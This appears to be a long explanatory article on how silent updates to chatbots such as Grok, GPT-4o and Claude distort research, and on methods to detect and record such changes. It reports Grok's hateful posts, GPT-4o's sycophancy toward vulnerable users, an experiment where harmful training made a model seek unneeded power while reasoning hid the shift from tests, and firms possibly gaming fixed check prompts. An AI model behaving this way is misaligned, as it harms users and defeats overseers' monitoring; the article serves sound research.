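| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Public bot's system prompt | Hours for the off-topic replies, longer for other effects | By an unnamed person, according to xAI | Explained the next day, wording withheld | Users | No evidence of it |
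| Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, July 2025 | Public bot's instructions | 16 hours | No, according to xAI | Explained after four days | Users | No evidence of it |
| ChatGPT's switching between models, September 2025 | Router | At least into October, end unknown | Yes | Plan announced, start date not | Users | No sign of it |
| GPT-5's handling of distress, October 2025 | Trained model | No planned end | Yes | Dated notice for ChatGPT, none for the API | OpenAI announced it | Probably |
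| Goblin metaphors, 2025–2026 | Trained model | At least five months, over several versions | No | Explained after more than five months | Users and OpenAI staff | Very probably |

How long an unwanted change lasted depended mostly on which layer of the system it came from. xAI could stop Grok's outbursts within hours or days by editing instructions. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. It found the cause of the goblin metaphors too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5.

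The layer where a change is made also affects whether researchers can recreate it later. The New York Times could rerun Grok under several old prompts because xAI had published them. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the April version of GPT-4o, because the company never released the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Planned changes were not always better disclosed than accidents. Users had to discover for themselves that OpenAI's planned router was running, but the company eventually explained the goblins, which nobody had planned, in more detail than any other change in the table.

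Users noticed six of the seven changes before the company explained them. During the April weekend, for example, Fortune reported on a screenshot in which GPT-4o encouraged a user who claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet". But the table can't show that users usually notice, because it would omit any change that nobody noticed or announced. Even the Princeton audit, which measured GPT-5's reversal in October 2025, did not connect it to OpenAI's update.

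The API column has the least certain answers, although most researchers collect their data through the API.

### How a hidden change damages a study

Lin separates two questions about any psychological study of a language model. One is what its scores mean. The other is what its design allows researchers to conclude about cause and effect, which depends on four kinds of validity:

- Internal validity: the treatment, and not something else, caused the difference.
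- External validity: the result also holds elsewhere, including in other versions of the model.
- Statistical conclusion validity: the analysis supports the conclusion.
- Construct validity: the treatment and the outcome represent what the researchers say they represent.

A hidden update can damage all four, as a hypothetical example illustrates. A team asks a chatbot 100 questions a day for ten days and counts the flattering answers. The usual version flatters the user in 20% of its answers. On three of those days, the company serves a changed version that flatters the user in 50% of its answers.

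The team finds 140 flattering answers from the seven normal days and 150 from the other three, which together are 29% of the 1,000 answers. The usual 95% margin of error is about 3 points, so the team reports a range of 26% to 32%. Neither version's rate is in that range. Asking 1,000 questions a day would make the result more misleading, because the margin would shrink to less than 1 point around the same 29%.

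The 29% depends on the company's release schedule as much as on the chatbot. The pooled rate would have been 23% if the changed version had been live for one day, and 38% if it had been live for six. The margin of error does not reflect this, because it covers only the randomness of the answers.

The damage is greater if the team is testing for a causal effect. Suppose it wants to know whether a chatbot flatters people more when they mention having had a bad day. It asks 300 questions without such a remark while the usual version is live, then 300 with the remark during the three changed days. Flattery rises from 20% to 50%. The difference is about eight times its standard error, so it would pass any ordinary significance test even if the remark had no effect. Lin lists this problem, version-drift confounding, as a threat to internal validity.

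The overlap need not be complete. The size of the false effect is:

(share of the second condition's answers that came from the changed version − share of the first condition's) × difference between the versions

If the first condition runs on days 1 to 5, the second on days 6 to 10, and the changed version is live on days 6 to 8, the false effect is (0.6 − 0) × 30 = 18 points. If the changed version is live on days 4 to 6 instead, the false effect is (0.2 − 0.4) × 30 = −6 points, so the remark appears to reduce flattery.

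Random interleaving solves this part of the problem. If the team randomly decides for each question whether to include the remark, each condition gets about 30% of its answers from the changed version. Both conditions then come out at around 29%, and the false effect disappears.

The mixture remains, however, and it can distort real effects too. Suppose that asking for frank criticism cuts flattery from 20% to 10% in the usual version and from 50% to 20% in the changed one. An interleaved study would find an average reduction of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points, although the reduction was 10 points in the usual version and 30 in the changed one.

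In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a programmer's command-line tool, which adds its own text to each question, and later through direct API requests. A measure of how much the order of the options affected the answers differed by 0.057 between the two routes. The passage of time, rather than the tool's extra text, can explain this difference. When Huang repeated the test later through the tool alone, the measure shifted by 0.091 in the same direction. That left a difference of 0.034 between the routes in the opposite direction, which could have been chance.

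Huang's main data have a related weakness. Huang collected answers to one form of the questions at a time, so the date and the form changed together. For the models whose data took a week or more to collect, Huang could not properly check whether the answers had drifted during collection, and recommends that future studies mix the forms over time.

A hidden change also makes the sample smaller than it looks. Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent people. The ten-day study has 1,000 answers, but they come from only two versions of one chatbot, so the sample size is two for any claim about how the chatbot's versions behave in general.

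The team publishes its 29% as a result for the version listed in the company's documentation, and the company then withdraws the changed version. A second team repeats the study and finds 20%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Readers may conclude that the first team was careless or that its finding was a fluke, although both teams counted correctly. If nobody kept the changed version, no later study can establish why the results differ.

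Finally, a score can change for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. Lin adopts a strict definition of validity, which requires that the attribute exist in the model and that changes in it cause the changes in the score. Between June and August 2026, Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two of Huang's dilemmas, both about veterinary care. A researcher who averaged the remaining answers could have reported a shift in the model's moral views when only the set of questions it would answer had changed.

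### When the grader changes

Many studies use a second language model to score the first one's answers, and the second model can change too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how large the resulting error can be. Twelve models graded the same 977 essays, which students had written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, about three-quarters of the spread between human-graded essays. A school that made this switch between two years would see its pupils' scores fall by that much even if their writing had stayed the same.

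The other four version changes that Sunkavalli tested also shifted the scores, with effects ranging from a 71-point drop to a 125-point rise. These versions were all openly named, but an alias could produce the same error without the researcher choosing a new grader.

Researchers often validate a grader by correlating its scores with human ones, but that check would have missed the problem. The two Sonnet versions had almost the same correlation, 0.51 and 0.53. Correlation shows whether the grader puts essays in roughly the right order, and it stays the same if every score drops by 133 points.

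If the grader in a study of flattery became stricter, an unchanged chatbot would look more sycophantic. Interleaving the conditions would keep the comparison between them fair, as it does when the chatbot changes, but the overall level of sycophancy measured would still be wrong.

Researchers can correct much of this error by having both versions grade the same answers. In Sunkavalli's tests, 100 essays with human scores were enough to reduce the false decline from 133 points to almost nothing on average, though a single correction would typically still be off by about 7 points. The correction subtracts one number, so it assumes that the new grader is stricter by the same amount on all answers. That assumption failed in two of four sets of English essays, where the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones.

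Researchers can also blame a hidden update too readily. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o judge the answers of a program that could choose among 11 ways of responding and gradually came to favour those that won. Liu measured how far the preferences the program learned on one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026 the carry-over averaged 1.18 on Liu's scale, where anything above 0.5 counted as strong. In June it was exactly zero in all eight repetitions, although Liu had requested the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o. Liu called a silent update the only plausible explanation.

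The exact zeros seem at least as likely to have come from a fault in the program, or from a different model behind the reseller's service, as from an update by OpenAI. Liu had reached GPT-4o through a reseller, and later, on 27 June, requests for the same snapshot through a different service again produced strong carry-over. Exact zeros are also suspicious in a procedure with so much randomness, since two separate rounds of learning should rarely end in identical preferences. They would be expected if the program had stopped learning altogether, perhaps because it could not read the grader's verdicts.

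The Princeton audit also ran its API tests through an intermediary, OpenRouter, but its finding is better supported because the audit used GPT-4o as a partial control and the finding is consistent with an announced update.

### Which claims survive

Claims that a chatbot did something at least once hold up best. If a team saved a conversation in which ChatGPT praised someone for stopping their medication, later updates don't change the fact that it happened. However, after September 2025, a reply in a GPT-4o chat might have come from another model, so the conversation would support a claim about ChatGPT but not necessarily one about GPT-4o.

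Claims that a chatbot never does something are among the weakest. On 6 July 2025, a researcher could have searched thousands of Grok's replies without finding any praise for Hitler, but the result would have been out of date by 8 July, when Grok praised him.

Side-by-side comparisons survive almost as well if researchers interleave the conditions. If a chatbot flattered users more when they stated their opinion first, and both kinds of question went to the same mixture of versions, the effect was real for that mixture. This doesn't hold if a router chooses the model according to the question, because the two kinds of question may then go to different models.

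Comparisons between two companies' chatbots are more fragile than effects found within one chatbot, even when the tests run on the same day. The difference is real on that day, but an update from either company can reverse it. An effect found within one chatbot can also change with an update, but only one company's updates are involved.

A measured level of a trait, such as a 29% rate of flattery, holds up only if the researchers know which version of the chatbot produced it. In Sunkavalli's results, all twelve graders had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on the same essays. A study's ranking of ten kinds of question by how much flattery they attract may therefore hold up better than its estimate of the overall rate of flattery.

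Claims that a trait is stable over time are even harder to defend. Lin writes that evidence of reliability "expires with each new version", so a chatbot that gave consistent answers in March has to be tested again after an update. But Lin also cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who did not write the moral-dilemma study, and who gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a personality questionnaire every two weeks for about four months. The scores stayed stable even though the period included two versions of the model. Instructions to play a particular character could still shift them, however, so the stability applied to one way of prompting the model.

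A stable score can also hide a change. Between June and August, one of Huang's measures for Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved while another stayed the same to three decimal places. A team that tracked only the second measure would have reported no change.

The weakest claims are about what "the model" values or is. They require everything the other claims require, and they also assume that the model's name refers to a single system. The public Grok of July 2025 gave more right-wing answers than the version sold to businesses, so "Grok is conservative" could be true of one version but not the other. What a chatbot says about itself is especially unreliable when it can search for what others have written about it.

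Holding the version fixed would not be enough to support such claims. Lin compares giving a language model a personality questionnaire to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer gives its maximum reading every time, which reveals little about the water. Likewise, a model may consistently agree that it worries about the future because such sentences are common in its training data, and this consistency is no evidence that it worries.

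Under Lin's framework, more ambitious claims require more evidence. Using a model to classify text mainly requires accuracy and consistency. Describing a model's own behaviour in psychological terms also requires evidence that the terms fit, and using it to explain human thought also requires evidence that its internal processes are informative about people. Failing to control for an update is a problem for a study at any of these levels, but it is most serious for the most ambitious claims.

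### What researchers can still conclude

One view is that chatbot research only records what a product was like on a particular date, much like a survey of supermarket prices. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* comes close to this view when it warns that particular results quickly lose relevance because companies update their models so often. The view seems right for findings about the level of a trait.

But dated records can matter long after the product has changed. If someone came to harm during a conversation in late April 2025, how ChatGPT behaved that week matters, and a test of today's version can't establish it. Some research is also about how models in general come to behave as they do. The experiments on small open models tested a mechanism by spreading goblin metaphors from one system prompt to others, and an update to ChatGPT doesn't make their results obsolete.

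A more optimistic view is that an effect is sound if it appears in version after version. Repetition does rule out a single unusual update as the cause. Huang's study offers this kind of support, since the form of the question affected the answer in all 23 configurations of the ten models it tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The same study also shows how repetition can mislead. A consistent model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes it. Huang measured departures from this pattern on a scale from −1 to 1, then separated the effects of the word "yes" or "no", the order of the options, and a preference for affirmative verdicts even when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B.

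| Model, with reasoning off | Result of the conventional test | Preference for an affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.26 |

The older model tended to choose the word "no" and the option printed last, while the newer one had acquired a preference that the conventional test can't detect. On that test, the bias therefore seems to have almost vanished between the two models. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and assume that similar scores in five versions have the same cause. Repeated results are more convincing when the test separates the possible causes and the versions come from companies that have not trained on each other's outputs.

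Many researchers would prefer to avoid the problem by testing dated snapshots, which is clearly better than using an alias and would have protected a study from the April update to GPT-4o. Huang's results for Sonnet 4.6 are the best evidence that snapshots may not be enough. Anthropic states that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and Huang used one such name throughout. Yet with reasoning switched off, the measure of option order's effect on the answers went from −0.176 in June to −0.091 in August.

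The model also reasoned less often when Huang requested a low level of reasoning, doing so before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it can change the software around the model, including the router, the safety filters and the way the model's words are selected, but describes the effects as "minor differences". Huang could not identify which part had changed and found no notice of the change.

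The size of this drift is uncertain. The main comparison had only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found similar declines of 41% to 48%. The main comparison also ran through the command-line tool. Huang checked that the text the tool added had changed only in its date and version stamps, but the model could read those stamps. But when Huang put identical questions to Claude models two to four weeks apart, 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers matched, so repeating a question does not normally produce large shifts.

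Snapshots can also disappear. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli between the Portuguese and English halves of the study, so it graded only the essays in the Portuguese half.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, solve more of the problem. Researchers who run such a model on their own computers can keep the weights, instructions and software fixed, so another team can repeat the test years later. This advantage is smaller when they use a hosting company, because the company may change the software around the model and outsiders may be unable to verify what it is serving.

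The main objection to studying a fixed, downloaded model is that most people talk to a different one. Even a careful study of such a model could not have measured how much ChatGPT flattered users in April 2025, because OpenAI never released that version for download. Open models are therefore better for studying mechanisms, while deployed chatbots are better for studying what the public encounters.

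The last position is that researchers can make use of these changes. If a company changes a chatbot on a known date, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control takes the place of a treatment they would assign. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used a US government directive that made Claude Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026 in this way. For developers who had been using Fable 5, the study measured how often projects accepted their code before, during and after the suspension, with developers who had never used the model as a control group.

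The method subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the affected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the acceptance rate fell from 60% to 54% among Fable 5 users and from 58% to 56% among the others. The estimated effect of losing the model would be a drop of 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. This assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension, which the researchers cannot prove.

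Researchers rarely get such good conditions for studying a persona change. The suspension had public dates and affected every Fable 5 user at once. A silent update has no public date, so researchers can use it only after someone discovers when it began. A control group may also be hard to find. People who had not yet received the April update would have made a good one, but the rollout lasted only about a day.

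The change may also happen in several steps. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) used Replika's removal of erotic role-play to study how people react when a companion's identity seems to break. After the update, the chatbot met sexual messages with replies such as "let's change the subject". According to the study, the company may have adjusted its filters several more times in the following weeks, so users who wrote about their distress on different days could have been reacting to different versions.

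Even a change with exact dates usually alters several things at once, as OpenAI's April update did. A study of people who used ChatGPT that week could estimate the whole update's effect on them, but not how much of that effect came from the flattery.

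## Detecting and recording silent changes

The Princeton audit could measure GPT-5's reversal only because another project had run the same conversations two months earlier. Researchers can plan such comparisons by sending a chatbot the same prompts at intervals, saving the answers, and testing whether later answers differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.

Silent changes are hard to detect because a model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. Most services choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely word. Yet in a small experiment reported in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent gpt-4o-mini each prompt 20 or 30 times at that setting and still received several different answers per prompt on average. One reason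 is that companies process many users' requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. Researchers therefore need to measure how much an unchanged model's answers vary before they can recognise a change.

### Model Equality Testing step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only the model's answers. They used it mainly to check whether companies that host open models serve the published version, but it can also compare an API with its own past. A researcher would proceed as follows:

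1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt, each at most 50 tokens long. These 250 answers are the reference sample.
3. Collect another 250 answers later, with the same prompts and settings.
4. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. Average these counts for pairs within the old sample, pairs within the new sample, and pairs with one answer from each.
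5. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the average for the mixed pairs. The result measures the distance between the samples.
6. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that something has changed.

Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If the model is the same, an old and a new answer should also match at about 12 positions, so the distance should be about 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The shuffles show how often chance would produce a distance that large.

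The 5% threshold means that about one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. A researcher who ran the test daily would get about 18 false alarms a year, so each alarm needs to be checked by repeating the test with fresh answers.

The test also misses real changes. When Gao and colleagues tried it on open models that they had compressed or given a hidden watermark, its median detection rate was 77.4%. A harder version, which compared characters instead of tokens, distinguished most pairs of different models every time, but it told Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time. That last result is probably the better guide to a silent update, since the old and new versions of a chatbot are usually closely related.

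The prompts don't have to be related to what the company changed. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time. They also tested 31 commercial services that hosted Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published.

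In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had much less success with the method. It detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. They also found that different serving software could make two copies of the same model look different. Researchers should therefore measure the detection rate for the kind of change they care about before relying on the method.

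### Testing for a change of manner

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features that are closer to a persona than wording is, such as emotional tone, positive or negative sentiment, and length. A difference in wording alone does not show that a chatbot has become colder or more flattering. Software scores every text on each feature, and a statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the whole spread of scores in two samples. If a chatbot became warmer to some users and colder to others, its average warmth could stay the same, but the spread would change.

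Dima and colleagues had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts per model. They first compared two halves of each model's texts and correctly found no difference for any of the five. They then mixed texts from two models to imitate an update during data collection. By measuring how predictable the text was, they detected a shift of 4 or 5 percentage points in the mixture but missed a shift of 1 point. A router that diverted 1% of messages could therefore go undetected in a test on 22,000 texts.

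Tone, sentiment and length separated the models well, while scores for "authenticity" and social confidence sometimes did not. Testing more features produces more false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Dividing the threshold by the number of features keeps that chance below 5% but makes small changes harder to detect.

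Software that scores sentiment by counting words cannot distinguish deserved praise from flattery. To detect the GPT-4o update of April 2025, researchers would have needed prompts such as a bad business plan, and a grader who could judge whether the model's praise was justified.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Frequent testing soon becomes expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench ran standard tests on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method uses token probabilities that some APIs return with the answer. A model assigns a probability to every possible token before producing one, and these APIs report the probabilities of the most likely few.

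Changes are far easier to detect from a model's reported probabilities than from its words alone. Suppose a model's chance of beginning an answer with "Hello" falls from 60% to 58%. A researcher who saw only the words would need about 9,500 answers from before the change and another 9,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A few dozen reported probabilities can be enough, even though they fluctuate a little.

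Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, ask for one token in return, and compare the average log probabilities from one day with those from the day before. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

They monitored 189 API endpoints (each a model as offered by a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, including one to Grok 4. None involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its snapshots stable, although a one-token reply to the prompt "x" cannot reveal every kind of change.

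The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes but could not find out what had changed. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The method is also limited because only 23% of the endpoints the team could contact through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids that restriction. The method looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, because a tiny change in the model can then determine which one it picks. A model gives each word a score, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). Suppose the only two likely words both score 5.00 and an update raises one of them to 5.01. That word's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at temperature 1, but to more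 than 99.99% at temperature 0.001.

To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose answers don't all start with the same word. They then collect 50 answers to each of five of these prompts as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 in all. On a set of deliberately altered models, the method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only the answers scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

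In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method fails when an API hides the model's reasoning, because the researchers cannot see the first word the model produces.

These inexpensive tests can raise an alarm after a harmless hardware change, and they don't show whether the persona has changed. They monitor only APIs, so they would have missed the April update to GPT-4o if it reached only ChatGPT. It makes sense to run them every hour and follow each alarm with a larger test of the traits under study.

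### What a finding of no change means

A test that finds no change may have been too weak to detect one. Kaplan addresses this by treating a behavioural test like a laboratory scale, which technicians check by repeating measurements and weighing known weights before they trust it.

Every version of a model answered every question twice so that it could be compared with itself. On questions about whether the model would take power or resources it did not need, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Of 40 such comparisons, 2 looked like real changes at the usual 95% level, the number expected by chance.

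Kaplan varied the proportion of harmful medical advice in the 6,000 training answers from none to all. Even harmless training can change a model, so the baseline is a version trained only on correct answers. For each proportion, the table shows how much less often Qwen3.5-9B declined unneeded power or resources than the baseline did.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
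|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. Yet with reasoning on, the harmful training seemed to do almost nothing until it made up nearly all of the data. In a separate experiment at the same 75% share, just 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, hid most of the change, reducing the gap from 21 points to 5.

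Kaplan suggests that the training may have changed mainly the model's direct answers, since the examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also restore behavior from the model's original safety training. The experiments show that reasoning can hide a large change, but they covered only two small open models and no updates by companies, so they do not measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

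Kaplan wants every study to report the smallest detectable change, meaning the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. Suppose a team asks 100 independent questions in May and another 100 in June, and finds flattery in 20% of the answers both times. The standard error is about 5.7 points, so the smallest detectable change is about 16 points, and the team cannot rule out a substantial rise.

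Adding questions improves detection more than improving the grader does, because the grader caused only 2% to 16% of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Paraphrases of one question do not count as separate questions, since a model tends to answer them alike.

Kaplan showed that, with reasoning on, the 75% version differed from the comparison model by at most 3 points. Such a limit applies only to the setting tested.

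### What a study should record

Researchers who use a chatbot's website may be unable to report the exact model version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) had this problem when they tested Claude models in *Test Before You Deploy*. They recorded the visible model name and the time, and ran each of 25 prompts three to five times. For one task, the code Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed every check, but the code it wrote the next day failed one. They thought this suggested a silent change.

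That is weak evidence. An unchanged model that failed the check in 10% of attempts would have about a 24% chance of passing all five attempts one day and failing at least one of five the next. With 25 prompts, this could easily happen for at least one of them.

Abraham and Bucknall mention two general reporting formats from 2025: STREAM, for the evaluations in companies' model reports, and Audit Cards, which record the context and methods of an assessment. Studies of a deployed chatbot's persona need more detail about how researchers accessed the chatbot. The table applies eight items to the episodes described above.

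| What to record | A case it would help to identify | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time of every answer, with the time zone | Grok's 16-hour outburst in July 2025, once xAI published the times | The goblin metaphors, which had no clear start |
| Interface: app, API, public bot or reseller | Grok's political slant in 2025, which the business version largely lacked | GPT-5's change in October 2025, which probably reached both the app and the API |
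| Account type | The return to an earlier GPT-4o, which reached free users first | Grok's outbursts, which anyone on X could see |
| Model identifier supplied with the answer | The 2026 fault in which users chose GPT-5.5 but received answers labelled GPT-5.4 | The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had no version name |
| System prompt, or the published version and its date | xAI's July 2025 instruction to make "politically incorrect" claims | The unpublished lines that xAI blamed for the "MechaHitler" posts |
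| Memory and custom instructions | ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026, if it was copying old chats | GPT-4o's flattery, which came from training |
| Routing notices and labels | ChatGPT's switching between models in September 2025 | The August 2026 reply whose label and metadata named different models |
| Repeated control prompts | GPT-4o's flattery, if some prompts invited praise | Grok's hateful replies, if no prompt included a hostile thread |

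The first seven items mostly help researchers sort their data after someone discovers a change. Control prompts can reveal a change that nobody has announced, so they deserve the most care. Researchers should mix them into the main study throughout data collection and keep the full answers, so that a better grader can score them later. They should also record whether search and reasoning were on, since both can change the results.

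The number of control prompts a team needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. It needs about 36 independent answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattery from 20% to 50%, and about 1,090 for a rise from 20% to 25%. A small daily set could therefore catch an obvious change like the one in April 2025, but would probably miss a slow drift unless the team pooled answers over weeks.

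The timing of checks also matters. The faulty Grok update was live from about 11 p.m. to 3 p.m. Pacific time the next day, so a daily check at 6 p.m. would have missed it. With checks every eight hours, two would have taken place while it was live.

The team should also send the same prompts to an open-weight model running on its own computer. If that model's scores change too, the cause is probably the team's software or grader.

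### What companies disclose

Companies could spare researchers much of this work by publishing what they change. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI developers on their public documentation, with questions about version names, changelogs, safety evaluations and the retirement of old models. On average, the developers earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

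Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach through the API is the one the company evaluated. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not state which dated version produced the results. The developers also do not name the snapshots behind their chatbots.

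Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents. A researcher who saves the code can later check whether the deployment has changed. Companies that keep their models secret might be able to publish such codes without releasing the models, though outsiders would have to trust that the code matched the model that was running.

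The scores are approximate. One person assigned them, and a co-author checked the evidence but did not rescore the companies. The paper also gives two different counts, three and four, of developers that document behaviour changes in existing versions. A company can earn points for a clear retirement policy, which is useful to developers but does little to reveal a persona change. The scorecard measures what companies publish, so a low score does not show that a company changes its models more often than others.

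### Proposals to require disclosure

According to Abraham and Bucknall, the EU's AI Act requires documentation and monitoring of general-purpose models after release, but the rules don't clearly define which changes are large enough to report or re-evaluate. The European Commission's guidelines offer a threshold based on computing power, which applies mainly to further training. Editing a system prompt takes almost no computing power, so this threshold would not cover xAI's changes to Grok.

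They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability:** a large change in abilities or in refusals of harmful requests would require a full new evaluation.
- **Drift:** a measurable change in answers to a large set of fixed prompts would require updated documentation.
- **Component:** a change to a part such as the system prompt, router, safety filter or retrieval system would require a log entry within a set time.

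The component trigger would have covered OpenAI's router and xAI's edits to Grok's instructions. It would have worked less well for accidents, such as xAI's unintended restoration of old lines in July 2025, though an automatic log could have recorded that change. The drift trigger could have detected GPT-4o's flattery, but only if the fixed prompts tested for it. Goblin metaphors might have been too rare to reach any reasonable threshold.

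Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the cost, greater exposure to audits and loss of flexibility. OpenAI gave another reason in 2024, when it said describing how two versions differed was an unsolved research problem. Companies that test many versions at once would have many entries to write, and a detailed description of a new safety filter could help people evade it.

These objections are strongest against a duty to explain or measure every change, and much weaker against a duty to record which component changed, when, and for which users. A developer could write such a record without knowing how the change affected the persona, and without revealing the wording of a prompt or the design of a filter. The record would still have let researchers separate data collected before OpenAI's router started from data collected after.

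A company could also stay within a fixed threshold by keeping its model steady on the official prompts while the model's behavior changed elsewhere, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving approved outsiders a secret set. A log can omit effects the company didn't notice, so independent tests would still be necessary.

Some companies' terms of service could discourage those tests. Six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way, and Cohere's terms forbid using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors who publish their methods and notify the company. Without it, a researcher who monitors a model for silent changes may be breaking the company's terms.
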